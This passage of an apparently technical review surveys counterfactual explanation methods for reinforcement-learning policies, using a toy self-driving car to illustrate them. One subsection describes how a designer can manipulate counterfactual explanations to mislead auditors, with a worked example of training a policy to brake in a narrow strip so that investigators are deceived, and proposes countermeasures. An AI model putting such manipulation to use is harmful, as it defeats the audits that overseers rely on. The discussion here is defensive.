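Stability conflicts with closeness to the original state. The state with a gap of 27.9 metres and a speed of 14.1 m/s is just past the boundary, so the car brakes, but a change of as little as 0.14 units in the wrong direction stops the braking. If we want the car to brake in every state within one unit, we have to move to about 27.6 metres and 14.9 m/s. The extra change is small here, and it protects against noise. But some actions are right only in a narrow range of states, such as firing when an enemy is exactly in line, and this stability requirement would rule out true counterfactuals for those actions. It would also rule out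 states where a neighbouring state gets a different button with the same effect. For policies, it makes more sense to base the radius on sensor noise and to treat equivalent actions as one.

The condition on direction is the least convincing of the three, because whether a change is perpendicular to the boundary depends on the units. With speed in m/s, the first row of the table in this section is perfectly aligned with the normal (a cosine of 1), while the second row, which was perfectly aligned in km/h, has a cosine of 0.58. Shortening only the gap, to 20 metres, gives a cosine of 0.45, though this may be the easiest of the three changes to understand. The condition also fits poorly with Bender and colleagues' own method, which deliberately changes one concept at a time rather than moving directly towards the boundary.

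Researchers can't check these conditions directly for images, so they use substitutes. One is to train a second network to imitate the classifier and count how many flips also work on the imitation. This screens out changes that exploit a quirk of one network. For a policy, the second network would have to be trained to imitate that policy. A second agent trained from scratch might learn a different strategy, so a good counterfactual for one agent might have no effect on the other.

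Bender and colleagues admit that a pattern that fools both networks will pass the transfer test. On photographs of faces, one rival method produced flips that transferred 96.5 per cent of the time, often by painting masks and textures over the face. They therefore give most weight to whether retraining the classifier on the counterfactuals makes it more accurate on real images. This is a good measure for classifiers, but a policy has no correct labels to retrain on. One would have to start the environment from the changed state and let the agent learn from the rewards, which requires a state the simulator can load, not just a picture of one.

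### Manipulated counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) demonstrates that the designer of a classifier can also produce misleading answers on purpose. The manipulation worked against four common search methods, including a version of Wachter and colleagues' original one. The experiments used neural networks, and the designer was assumed to know which method the auditor would use. The paper does not establish whether the manipulation would work without that knowledge. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) adds that bad actors could use such techniques to hide undesirable aspects of a model.

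The same idea would apply to policies, though neither paper deals with them. Suppose a manufacturer expects investigators to examine the car at a gap of 30 metres and a speed of 10 m/s on a dry road, and trains it to also brake at gaps between 29.0 and 29.2 metres. At 10 m/s the car crosses this strip in a fiftieth of a second, so its driving hardly changes. But the nearest counterfactual is now only 80 centimetres away, and the investigators will report that the car was about to brake.

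The first paper calls for counterfactuals that change little when the input changes slightly, and checking for this would help here. From 35 metres, the nearest braking gap would still be 29.2 metres, and it would be strange for a car about to brake to wait another 5.8 metres. Laugel and colleagues' test would also flag the strip, unless the manufacturer supplied the recordings and included one of the car braking at 29.1 metres, which would make the strip count as justified. Investigators should therefore record the car's driving themselves, and should choose the distance and the search method only once the manufacturer can no longer change the policy.

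## Requiring that the changed state can be reached

A search for the nearest changed state ignores how the environment could get there. For the car at 30 metres and 10 m/s on a dry road, one answer in the previous section was a gap of 28 metres and a closing speed of 14 m/s. If the closing speed rises steadily, it averages 12 m/s on the way, so the gap shrinks by those 2 metres in a sixth of a second. The relative deceleration is

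$$\frac{v'^2 - v^2}{2(d - d')} = \frac{14^2 - 10^2}{2 \times 2} = 24 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

If the car holds its own speed, the vehicle ahead must slow down at this rate. An emergency stop on a dry road reaches a deceleration of about 8 to 10 m/s².

The answer found with speed measured in km/h, 22.4 metres and 11.2 m/s, requires the vehicle ahead to brake only lightly, at about 1.6 m/s². It can be reached only by chance, because the search did not constrain braking. The third answer, which made the road half wet and left the rest almost unchanged, would require the road to get that wet in about 2.5 milliseconds.

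Reachability also depends on how much time we allow. If the vehicle ahead accelerated at 3 m/s² and then braked at 8 m/s², the car could arrive at 28 metres and 14 m/s about ten seconds later. Few people would accept that as an explanation of why the car isn't braking now.

The time steps also limit the gaps at which the car can decide to brake. At a steady 10 m/s, with a decision every half second, the car passes 30, 25 and 20 metres without braking and first brakes at 15. A gap of 19 metres is a valid and nearer counterfactual, but the car never makes a decision there. However, a reader told only that the car "would have braked at 15 metres" may conclude that it keeps a gap of one and a half seconds, when the rule on a dry road is two. It is therefore worth reporting both the nearest state, which locates the boundary, and the reachable state, which shows where this car will first brake.

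### RACCER

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) builds reachability into the search by looking for a sequence of actions that leads from the actual state to one in which the policy takes the desired action $a'$. It never edits states, so the environment produces every state it returns. It has to query the policy and run the environment, but doesn't need access to the network's internals.

RACCER gives each sequence of actions $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, which passes through states $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ and ends in $s'$, three costs:

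$$R = n, \qquad F = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad S = 1 - P\big(\pi(s') = a'\big).$$

$R$, which Gajcin and Dusparic call reachability, is the number of actions in the sequence. $F$ is low if the policy itself would probably take these actions. They call this fidelity, but it is different from a surrogate's rate of agreement with the policy. $S$ is low if the sequence reliably ends in a state where the policy takes $a'$, despite randomness in the environment. RACCER estimates $S$ by running the sequence ten times and counting how often it ends in such a state.

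The reason for $F$ is clearest in their example of an agent that can pick up a red or a blue key before going to a door. If the agent always prefers the blue key, the explanation "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" may be true, but it misrepresents the agent.

The three costs go into a single loss,

$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S,$$

after $R$ has been scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Take the version of the car that brakes with probability $1/(1+e^{-g/10})$, and count it as braking where that is the likelier action. On the way to 15 metres it has to refrain from braking at 30, 25 and 20 metres, with probabilities of 0.73, 0.62 and 0.50. The product is 0.23, so $F = 0.77$. Suppose also that in each half second there is a one in ten chance that the vehicle ahead speeds up to match the car, after which the gap stops shrinking. The car then reaches 15 metres with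 probability $0.9^3 = 0.73$, and $S = 0.27$. With a limit of 20 actions, as in Gajcin and Dusparic's experiments, three actions cost 0.15. If all the weights are 1, the loss is 1.19.

For a network that learns action values, these numbers depend on the scale of the rewards, because RACCER turns the values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives each action a share proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. If there are two actions and their values differ by 1, the worse one gets 27 per cent. Multiplying every reward by ten reduces this to about 0.005 per cent, although an agent that always takes the better action behaves exactly as before. The estimates are also imprecise because they come from only ten runs. If the true probability is 0.73, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.14.

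Also, $1 - S$ is not the probability that the policy will end up in such a state when it runs. The simulations replay a fixed list of actions regardless of the states that result, while a running policy would choose its actions based on those states. The loss adds its terms, so a short path that the policy would almost never take can score as well as one that it would certainly take but that almost never ends in the desired action.

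To find a good sequence, RACCER grows a tree with the actual state at its root. Each iteration walks down to a leaf, tries every action there, adds the resulting states and scores them by the loss. Where an action has random results, the tree samples from them. The scores then pass back up to the root, and the next walk chooses at each node $n$ the action with the highest

$$\bar{L}(n,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n,a)}}.$$

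Here $\bar{L}(n,a)$ is the average score of the states that followed action $a$, $N$ counts visits, and $C$ sets how strongly to favour neglected branches. After 300 iterations RACCER discards every state in which the policy doesn't take $a'$ and returns the remaining one with the lowest loss. (The walk favours high scores and the final choice favours low ones, so a working program has to flip the sign in one of them. The published description doesn't mention this.)

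### Realistic but out of reach

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which translates states from one action region to another, on two small grid games. In one of them, Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid where icy squares may hold it in place. GANterfactual-RL's states all counted as realistic, but their average reachability score was the worst possible. A state gets that score if it doesn't appear in a tree of up to 20 actions from the original state. RACCER's states averaged 0.15, or about three actions from the original.

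The two results are compatible because the realism test required only that the grid contain an agent and a goal. A state with the goal in a different square would pass, even though the agent cannot move the goal.

Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested GANterfactual-RL again, this time also allowing paths that start five steps before the original state. A search found such paths to fewer than 5 per cent of the states GANterfactual-RL generated in the same two games. The search could have missed some paths, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

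RACCER has the opposite weakness of sometimes returning nothing. In the other game, where the agent has to line up with a dragon and shoot it, RACCER found no answer for 123 of 500 questions. Gajcin and Dusparic attribute 80 of these to actions that a well-trained agent would never take from that state onward. If the dragon is in the rightmost column, for example, the agent never needs to go left. In the other 43 cases, the search failed. In Frozen Lake, 72 of the 77 unanswered questions involved actions that a well-trained agent would never take.

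An empty result can therefore be informative, but it doesn't show that the policy never chooses the action. The policy may well go left in states that the game can't reach from the current one. The reader also can't tell from an empty result whether the search missed a reachable state where the policy goes left or no such state exists.

### Looking ahead and looking back

The tree search only looks forward from the present, and it is slow. Gajcin found that one explanation could take an hour in simulations of highway driving and farming. The search also combines the three costs using weights that somebody has to choose. Two later variants replace the tree with an evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II, which starts with a set of action sequences, repeatedly combines and mutates them, and keeps the best. It treats the costs separately and returns every sequence unless another is at least as good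 on all three costs and better on at least one. The reader may get several explanations, such as a quick but unlikely path and a slower but more reliable one.

RACCER-Advance starts from the present state and looks for possible futures in which the policy would act differently. For the car with a steady closing speed, it finds that waiting a second and a half is enough. This is useful to a passenger who wants to know when the car will brake, but it does little to explain why the car isn't braking yet.

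RACCER-Rewind starts several steps back and searches for what would have had to be different for the policy to act differently now. It can change the agent's earlier actions and the random events around it. Its distance measure counts only the steps from the first changed action onwards, so changing the most recent action gives a smaller distance than changing one from five steps ago.

The two searches can give different answers for the same state. One second ago, the car was 40 metres behind the other vehicle and closing at 10 m/s. If the other vehicle had braked at 4 m/s² during that second, the gap would now be 28 metres and the closing speed 14 m/s. This is the same state that would take an impossible 24 m/s² to reach from the present, but from one second earlier it takes only firm, ordinary braking. If the other vehicle had braked slightly harder, the car would be just over the boundary.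 "It would have braked if the vehicle ahead had slowed down a second ago" is therefore a sensible explanation, but a forward search with a short limit would never find it.

The car couldn't have caused this itself, because it wasn't braking during that second, and braking would only have widened the gap. A backward search that changed the car's actions but left the traffic unchanged would find nothing. Whoever runs such a search should say which events it was allowed to change.

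### A simulated bike-sharing system

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) presents EARL, a Python library that provides the three RACCER variants and a version of GANterfactual-RL for non-image states through one interface. The paper tests them on a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing system. The state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each of five stations. The policy aims to avoid shortages by choosing a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to and how many to move, up to ten.

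The test used 100 of the 306 states that came up during a run, chosen because the best and worst actions differed greatly in them. All four methods returned an explanation for 99 per cent of these 100 states. In the table, the number of features changed is the reported share multiplied by 38.

| Method | Realistic states (%) | Features changed, out of 38 | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
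| GANterfactual-RL | 82 | 26 | under 0.001 |
| RACCER, tree search | 100 | 12 | 191 |
| RACCER-Advance | 100 | 22 | 35 |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100 | 23 | 71 |

GANterfactual-RL generates explanations quickly, but only after about 50,000 seconds (14 hours) of training. RACCER-Advance could produce some 1,400 explanations in that time, so the slower methods would finish first in an investigation of a few dozen decisions.

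"Realistic" in this table means that a state passes three constraints written by hand. A station can't hold more bikes than its capacity, can't lend out more than its capacity, and must have a shortage smaller than its capacity. These constraints rule out some impossible states, but they don't check, for example, whether the total number of bikes makes sense. RACCER's perfect scores follow from its design, because its states come from the simulator. They show that the simulator respects the three constraints, but not that those states could occur in New York.

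The number of changed features is a more practical concern. Reaching another state takes time, during which the weather, the demand and the stock of bikes all change. An explanation in which 22 of 38 features differ shows a situation where the policy acts differently, but the reader can't tell which differences mattered. One could restore the features to their original values one at a time and query the policy after each change. The intermediate states might not be reachable, but querying them would still show what the policy responds to.

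The question in this comparison was also easy. There are $5 \times 5 \times 10 = 250$ combinations of stations and bike numbers, and any change of action counted, so moving seven bikes instead of six was enough. Gajcin's thesis reports an earlier run on the same system in which the methods had to reach a particular alternative action. Only 39 per cent of GANterfactual-RL's states then passed the same three constraints. RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind still found an answer every time, but always at the limit of five steps. Their certainty rounded to 0.00, meaning that repeating the same actions almost never led the policy to choose the target action again.

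Gajcin suspects the number of actions is the cause, since none of the simpler tasks had more than seven. With 250 actions there are about $10^{12}$ sequences of five, and the evolutionary search in the EARL comparison tries about 2,400 sequences (24 generations of 100). EARL's table reports neither certainty nor the likelihood of the path under the policy, so it doesn't show whether dropping the target action solved the problem.

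### What the simulator decides

All the RACCER variants need an environment that the program can set to a chosen state and run repeatedly. EARL's developers had to add a function for this even for the bike-sharing simulation. Real traffic can't be set to a chosen state, and logs of past drives don't record what would have happened after a different action. Gajcin notes that the method therefore doesn't apply directly when only recorded data is available. The running time also depends largely on how long each simulated step takes. In the highway simulation, RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind took about eight minutes per state.

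A learned model might substitute for a simulator when none is available. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) generate explanations from a world model, which predicts how the world will change after each action. If RACCER ran on such a model, however, "reachable" would mean only that the model predicts a path to the changed state.

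The same caution applies to hand-built simulators. If the simulated vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 3 m/s², the search will treat every state that requires harder braking as out of reach. If the simulated road is always dry, no explanation will include a wet road, although the car's policy depends on wetness. A simulator that allows impossible transitions can add states that can't occur, and RACCER will present those as reachable too. Anyone who claims that a state is reachable should name the simulator and the number of steps allowed.

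Even a perfect simulation of traffic omits some inputs that the policy can receive. The policy acts on sensor readings, and a faulty radar can report 19 metres when the gap is 30. The car will then brake at once, although no vehicle has closed the gap. An attacker who can alter the camera image can also produce inputs that no sequence of driving actions leads to. RACCER will miss all of these unless the simulator includes the faults and attacks. An engineer looking for such weaknesses needs to use the unrestricted search from the previous section, then check separately whether ordinary driving could also lead to each result.

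## Comparing the action taken with another action, course of events or policy

A counterfactual state shows where the policy would have acted differently, but not what the different action would have led to. If the car didn't brake at 30 metres, a passenger may want to know whether braking there would have helped. An engineer may want to know how the car drives from situations it normally never reaches, or the smallest change to its driving that would make it crash less often. These questions concern another action, another starting point and another policy, and each has its own methods.

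### Forcing another action

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes COViz, a program that shows people what would have happened if an agent had taken a different action. At each state of a simulated run, COViz saves the simulation, forces the agent to take its second-choice action and then returns control to the policy. It records the next seven states, reloads the saved simulation and lets the agent continue with its first choice. In the resulting video, a red rectangle represents the agent that took the second-choice action and moves away from the real agent. Amitai and colleagues tested COViz on a simulated highway, where the agent can speed up, slow down, change lanes or do nothing.

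The toy car shows how much the comparison depends on the length of the video. Suppose the car chooses an action every half second, braking reduces the closing speed by 6 m/s each second, and the vehicle ahead holds its speed. We start on a dry road with a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, a state in which the car doesn't brake. We then compare its normal run with a run where we force it to brake for the first half second.

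| Seconds later | Normal run | Forced to brake once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 m, closing at 10 m/s | 18.75 m, closing at 7 m/s |
| 3.5 | 4.75 m, closing at 1 m/s | 7 m, closing at 4 m/s |
| 4 | 4.25 m, closing at 1 m/s | 5.75 m, closing at 1 m/s |

A video that stops after 1.5 seconds makes early braking look much safer. After 4 seconds the speeds are equal and the gaps differ by only 1.5 metres, because the car that braked early brakes later the next time. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can often undo a single forced action, and they suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

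The same problem affected their choice of which states to show. When they picked states where the network rated its first choice far above the alternative, the agents went straight back to their original path and the two courses were almost identical. They therefore rank states by

$$\big| V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k}) \big|,$$

where $s^{p}_{i+k}$ and $s^{q}_{i+k}$ are the last states of the two courses and $V$ is the network's own estimate of future return. This finds deviations with lasting effects, but only effects that the network has learned to value. The simulated car that Rupprecht and colleagues trained apparently hadn't learned that hitting people is bad, so this ranking might well have passed over its most dangerous moments. The four top-ranked states that make up a summary are also unusual by design, and a viewer who sees only those will overestimate how much one action normally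 matters.

Even a perfect pair of videos shows only the consequences of the two actions, not what the policy computed. The toy car evaluates $2v - d + 20w$ and makes no forecast. If an explanation says "It didn't brake because braking would have gained only 1.5 metres", the distance is correct, but it can't be the reason because the car never computed it.

A network that estimates action values does forecast the reward that follows each action. Amitai and colleagues use a technique called reward decomposition to show this forecast beside the video, with separate bars for the reward expected from changing lanes, driving fast and keeping right. People identified the agents' preferences better with the video and bars together than with either alone. An engineer can also check the forecast against the outcomes. If the network predicts that slowing down will reduce the reward, but repeated runs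 show that it increases the reward, the estimate is wrong in that state.

### Starting the agent elsewhere

Videos of an agent in its usual surroundings may never show the situations in which it fails. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that always started in the same room of a four-room grid. It learned to reach the goal from there but typically failed when it started in a different room. Neither random recordings nor recordings of its most decisive moments showed the agent in the room where they later tested it.

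Frost and colleagues therefore use a second policy, called an exploration policy, to take the agent somewhere new. Their program runs the original policy, pauses it at a random moment, lets the exploration policy act for a fixed number of steps and then gives control back. The viewer watches what the original policy does from there. The exploration policy can only reach states that the environment allows. Placing the agent directly in a random state would be simpler, but many such states are impossible.

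For the toy car, an exploration policy could delay braking until the gap is 5 metres and the car is closing at 10 m/s. The car then brakes at once, as the boundary map predicts. But braking at 6 m/s², it needs 8.3 metres to stop closing, so it hits the vehicle ahead.

According to Frost and colleagues, such videos should help prepare people for a new starting point if nothing else changes and the agent could have reached that point in the training environment. The videos should also help if a wall disappears but the network's internal representation of the scene hardly changes, or if the physics changes in a few places and merely carries the agent into unfamiliar states. They are unlikely to help if the physics changes everywhere or if the agent could not have reached the new starting point in the training environment.

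The experiments tested only a change of starting point, and the user study gave mixed results. The experiments also relied on a hand-written exploration policy that covers all reachable states evenly. Such a policy is easy to write for a small grid, but in a complicated environment it would have to be learned, and might miss the states that matter. Because the policy covers states evenly, the share of videos that end in failure doesn't measure how often the agent fails in normal use. If five videos in ten end badly, the agent fails from many of the states it could be in, but it may rarely reach those states in normal use.

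### Changing the policy

Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, keep the environment as it is and look for the smallest change to the policy that would give it a chosen average return, higher or lower than its present one. Their method, COUNTERPOL, minimizes

$$\big| J(\pi) - R_{\text{target}} \big| + k\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of the new policy $\pi$, $R_{\text{target}}$ is the chosen return, $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $k$ sets how much closeness to it matters. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the action probabilities have moved. In a single state it is

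$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)},$$

and COUNTERPOL averages it over the states that the new policy visits. Take the version of the toy car that brakes with a probability of 27 per cent at 30 metres. Raising this to 50 per cent costs 0.11, and raising it to 90 per cent costs 1.13.

The program runs the current policy for a few episodes, estimates how to change the network to reduce the sum, makes a small adjustment and repeats until the return is close to the target. In practice, the divergence term kept the policy so close to the original that the target was hard to reach. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore replace $\pi_0$ in the formula with the current policy after every few adjustments (ten in most of their experiments).

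This solves the problem, but the penalty now limits each stage of the change and not the total. Many small stages can add up to a large change, so the result needn't be the smallest change or even a small one. The main results table lists the return reached and the number of updates, but not the final distance from the original policy. The number of updates is a poor substitute for that distance. In the pole-balancing task, a policy with a return of 368 needed about 108 updates to get down to 50 and about 1,340 to get down to 250, although 250 is much closer to the original return.

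Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that when the target is the highest possible return, their procedure is equivalent to trust-region training, a standard family of methods that improves a policy in limited steps. The "counterfactual policy" is then the result of more training. Readers can still learn from it, but they have to compare the two policies themselves.

The clearest example of COUNTERPOL is a half-trained policy for Lunar Lander with an average return of 50. It starts slowly, drops quickly after about half the distance and lands near the right-hand flag. With a target return of 100, the new policy descends evenly and lands a little further left, and with a target of 150 it also slows down before touching the ground. With a target of 0, it falls freely and lands outside the flags. This gives an engineer some idea of what to fix, but the explanation rests on people's descriptions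 of a few landings, and a policy can usually reach a given return in several ways. The toy car could lose the same amount of return by braking too late or by braking all the time, and COUNTERPOL would return whichever policy its search found.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose to aim at a particular behaviour instead of return. They define a behaviour measure $m(\pi)$ as any function that takes a policy and returns a number. For tailgating, it could be the average probability of not slowing down, over a set of observations in which the vehicle ahead is close. COUNTERPOL's objective then becomes

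$$\big| m(\pi) - m^* \big| + k\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $m^*$ is the desired level. One of their examples shows why a measure over many decisions is useful. A music service plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10 per cent of requests. Nothing is wrong with any single choice of that song, so an explanation of one decision would miss the fault.

Rachum and colleagues note that this version needs no new runs of the policy, because $m$ depends only on the policy's probabilities for a fixed set of observations. The penalty is also averaged over a set of states. If that set contains only scenes with a vehicle close ahead, the penalty doesn't limit how the policy changes in other scenes, so the set should also include plenty of ordinary driving.

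A better score on a collision measure doesn't guarantee fewer crashes. For a simulated highway, Rachum and colleagues define such a measure from six hand-picked scenes in which the agent's action led to a crash two steps later. The measure is the average probability that a policy takes those same actions in those scenes. A policy could bring it to zero by learning to slow down in those six scenes while still crashing in others. Because the measure covers only six scenes, one would have to run the policy to find out whether it crashes less often.

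A measure can also miss the behaviour it is meant to capture. If the overtaking measure tests whether the agent changes lanes 20 metres behind another vehicle, an agent that overtakes just as often but changes lanes at 10 metres will get a low score. Rachum and colleagues have built the simulator and the collision measure, but they haven't implemented the adapted COUNTERPOL, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

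### Changing a sequence of continuous actions

Dong and colleagues' method for continuous actions, such as doses of insulin, measures how far a new sequence of actions is from the recorded one by

$$D = \sum_t \frac{|a_t - a'_t|}{|a_t| + \delta},$$

where $a_t$ is the recorded action at step $t$, $a'_t$ is the new one, and $\delta$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The measure counts relative changes, which makes it very sensitive where the recorded action is near zero. If $\delta = 0.01$, raising a dose from 1.00 to 1.03 units costs about 0.03, but giving 0.03 units where the patient received none costs 3.

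The aim is to find the smallest $D$ for which the new run has a higher reward than the recorded one. Dong and colleagues solve an easier problem instead, maximizing the new run's reward minus $\lambda D$, where $\lambda$ is a chosen weight. They train a new policy with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and subtract $\lambda D$ at the end of each run. One trained policy can then produce alternatives for a set of recorded runs. A variant rules out some actions, for example by keeping the dose at 0.03 units whenever the patient's glucose is below 100 mg/dL.

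The easier problem can have a different answer. In the paper's illustration, an hour of glucose control earned a reward of 12.8, and the best alternative earned 13.7 with a $D$ of 1.13. If $\lambda = 1$, as in the paper's diabetes experiments, the alternative scores $13.7 - 1.13 = 12.57$. Leaving every dose unchanged would be the better solution of the two, with a score of 12.8.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and on a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine controls. Each recording lasted 20 steps, which is an hour for a patient. They generated several alternatives per recording (ten in the diabetes tests) and counted a success if at least one had a higher reward than the recording. For comparison, they re-ran the original policy without further training. In the diabetes tests, every variant of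 the method succeeded more often than the re-runs. The table gives the success rates for Lunar Lander with one strength of gravity and with three.

| Method | One gravity (%) | Three gravities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New policy, all actions free | 81 | 82 |
| New policy, some actions set by the original policy | 65 | 54 |
| New policy, engines off in some states | 31 | 42 |
| Original policy run again | 61 | 50 |

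In the last row, the original policy, unchanged, beat its own recording in 61 per cent of the cases with one gravity. When results vary by chance, the best of several attempts will often beat a single recording. If the recording and ten re-runs were all random draws from the same distribution, at least one re-run would beat the recording ten times out of eleven. A better alternative run in the other rows therefore doesn't show that the changed actions made it better.

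### What would have happened on the same occasion

Suppose an animal runs in front of the car. Many trials have shown that braking and swerving each avoid a collision half the time. This time the car braked and missed the animal. Would it also have missed the animal if it had swerved?

The trials can't show whether swerving would have worked, because two accounts with opposite implications both predict a success rate of 50 per cent for each action. Success may depend on the grip of the road at that spot, so that both actions work on good patches and neither works on bad ones. In that case, since braking worked, swerving would certainly have worked too. Or success may depend on the animal. If it keeps running, only braking works, and if it stops in the road, only swerving works. In that case, since braking worked, swerving would certainly have failed.

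Let $q$ be the share of occasions on which both braking and swerving would work. Given that braking worked, the chance that swerving would have worked is $q / 0.5$. The trials fix the success rate of each action, but $q$ could still be anything from 0 to 0.5, so this chance could be anything from 0 to 1. More trials don't narrow the range, because the car can take only one of the two actions on each occasion.

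The range is narrower when outcomes are closer to certain. If the action taken succeeds with probability $p_A$ and the other with probability $p_B$, it runs from

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_A + p_B - 1)}{p_A} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{\min(p_A,\, p_B)}{p_A}.$$

Suppose the action taken succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the alternative 80 per cent. If the action taken succeeded on a particular occasion, the probability that the alternative would also have succeeded could be anywhere from 78 to 89 per cent, and the two success rates alone cannot narrow that range. This uncertainty does not arise in an environment without chance.

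Repeating a simulation with the same random seed reuses the same random numbers, but the outcome of the other action still depends on how the simulator uses them. One programmer might make braking and swerving both succeed when a random number is below 0.5. Another might make braking succeed below 0.5 and swerving succeed above it. The two simulators have identical success rates but lead to opposite conclusions about what would have happened to the animal under the other action.

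### Structural causal models

A structural causal model makes such hidden assumptions explicit. It treats the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and some hidden noise,

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t),$$

so that all the chance is in $u_t$. To work out a counterfactual, one first infers which values of the noise fit what happened. One then keeps those values, changes the action and applies $f$ again. The difficulty is that many different functions produce the same transition probabilities.

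*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) illustrates this with four possible outcomes whose probabilities depend on the action.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Other action | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose outcome 2 occurred. A simple model places the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a segment as long as its probability, and draws a random point to select one. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5, and under the other action it would select outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same point would select outcome 4. The counterfactual outcome is therefore certain once the order is fixed, but the order cannot be determined from data.

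Oberst and Sontag consider outcome 3 unreasonable here, because the other action makes it less likely while leaving the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability, which allows the outcome to change from $i$ to $j$ only if switching actions multiplies the probability of $j$ by more than it multiplies the probability of $i$. In the example, this rules out outcomes 1 and 3.

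They then choose a particular model that meets the condition, the Gumbel-max model. It picks the outcome with the highest value of

$$\log p_j + g_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of outcome $j$ under the action in question and $g_j$ is a random bonus, drawn independently for each outcome from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. This reproduces the probabilities exactly. For the counterfactual, one keeps the bonuses and changes only the probabilities. A program can draw many sets of bonuses, keep those in which outcome 2 wins under the action taken, and count which outcomes win under the other action. In this example, outcome 2 occurs again about 77 per cent of the time and outcome 4 occurs the other 23 per cent.

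In the animal example, counterfactual stability implies that swerving would certainly have worked, because success is equally likely under both actions. That conclusion is right if grip determines the outcome, but wrong if the animal's behaviour does. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data alone can't distinguish their model from any other with the same probabilities.

Later work has nevertheless used the model widely. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) uses it to get a single answer when searching for sequences of actions that would have led to a better result. Dong and colleagues use no causal model, but their new runs draw random events afresh, so they show what other actions can lead to, not what would have happened in the recorded hour.

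### Bounds instead of one answer

In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across all the structural causal models that fit the known probabilities. In one of their small examples, a system in state 0 could have stayed there or moved to state 1 or 2, and it moved to state 1. They ask where it would have gone had it started in state 1. From there it normally moves to state 0 with a probability of 40 per cent and to state 2 with 60 per cent.

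| Assumptions | To state 0 (%) | To state 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the probabilities | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| Gumbel-max | 35 | 65 |
| Stability and monotonicity | 40 | 60 |

The last row adds an assumption that Lally and colleagues call counterfactual monotonicity. Under this assumption, an outcome that occurred can't be less likely in the counterfactual than it normally is, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't can't be more likely. States 0 and 2 were both possible but didn't occur, so their probabilities can't rise above the normal 40 and 60 per cent. Because the two must add up to 100 per cent, both remain unchanged. The Gumbel-max model violates the assumption by raising state 2 to 65 per cent.

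Monotonicity is an assumption about the mechanism, even if it sounds reasonable. In the animal example, assuming it raises the lowest possible chance that swerving works from 0 to 50 per cent, and assuming stability raises it to 100. Yet the true chance is 0 if success depends on whether the animal stops. Anyone reporting a narrow range should therefore list the assumptions that narrowed it.

Without such assumptions, the ranges can become useless over many steps. If each of ten steps allows any probability from 0 to 1, almost anything could have happened by the end. The ranges were also hard to compute, because a direct search has to cover every function from states and actions to next states. With ten states and four actions, there are $10^{40}$ of these. Lally and colleagues derive formulas that avoid the search, and report that their method runs between 4 and 251 times faster than one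 based on Gumbel-max. They use the ranges to find alternative policies that maximize worst-case reward.

All of this applies only to environments with finitely many states and known transition probabilities, which excludes most policies that play games from images. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) relaxes the requirement on transition probabilities by deriving bounds when they are known only to within a range.

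### When averages are enough

Many questions can be answered without any of these assumptions. Choosing between braking and swerving requires knowing how often each works in that situation, which can be estimated by running each action many times in a simulator. With 1,000 runs, the estimate of a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The choice doesn't depend on whether the two actions would succeed on the same occasions. If braking works half the time, swerving has a 50 per cent success rate whether it works exactly when braking does or exactly when braking fails.

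Oberst and Sontag prove this more generally. The counterfactual reward, averaged over all the runs that the old policy would produce, equals the new policy's ordinary expected reward. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses this result to check its software. In a grid world, counterfactual versions of many recorded paths gave results indistinguishable from those of newly simulated paths.

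In an environment with chance events, a comparison like COViz's should repeat both actions many times. Finding that slowing down avoided a collision in 900 of 1,000 runs, and that keeping speed did so in 700, would be more informative than one pair of videos, in which either outcome may be due to chance.

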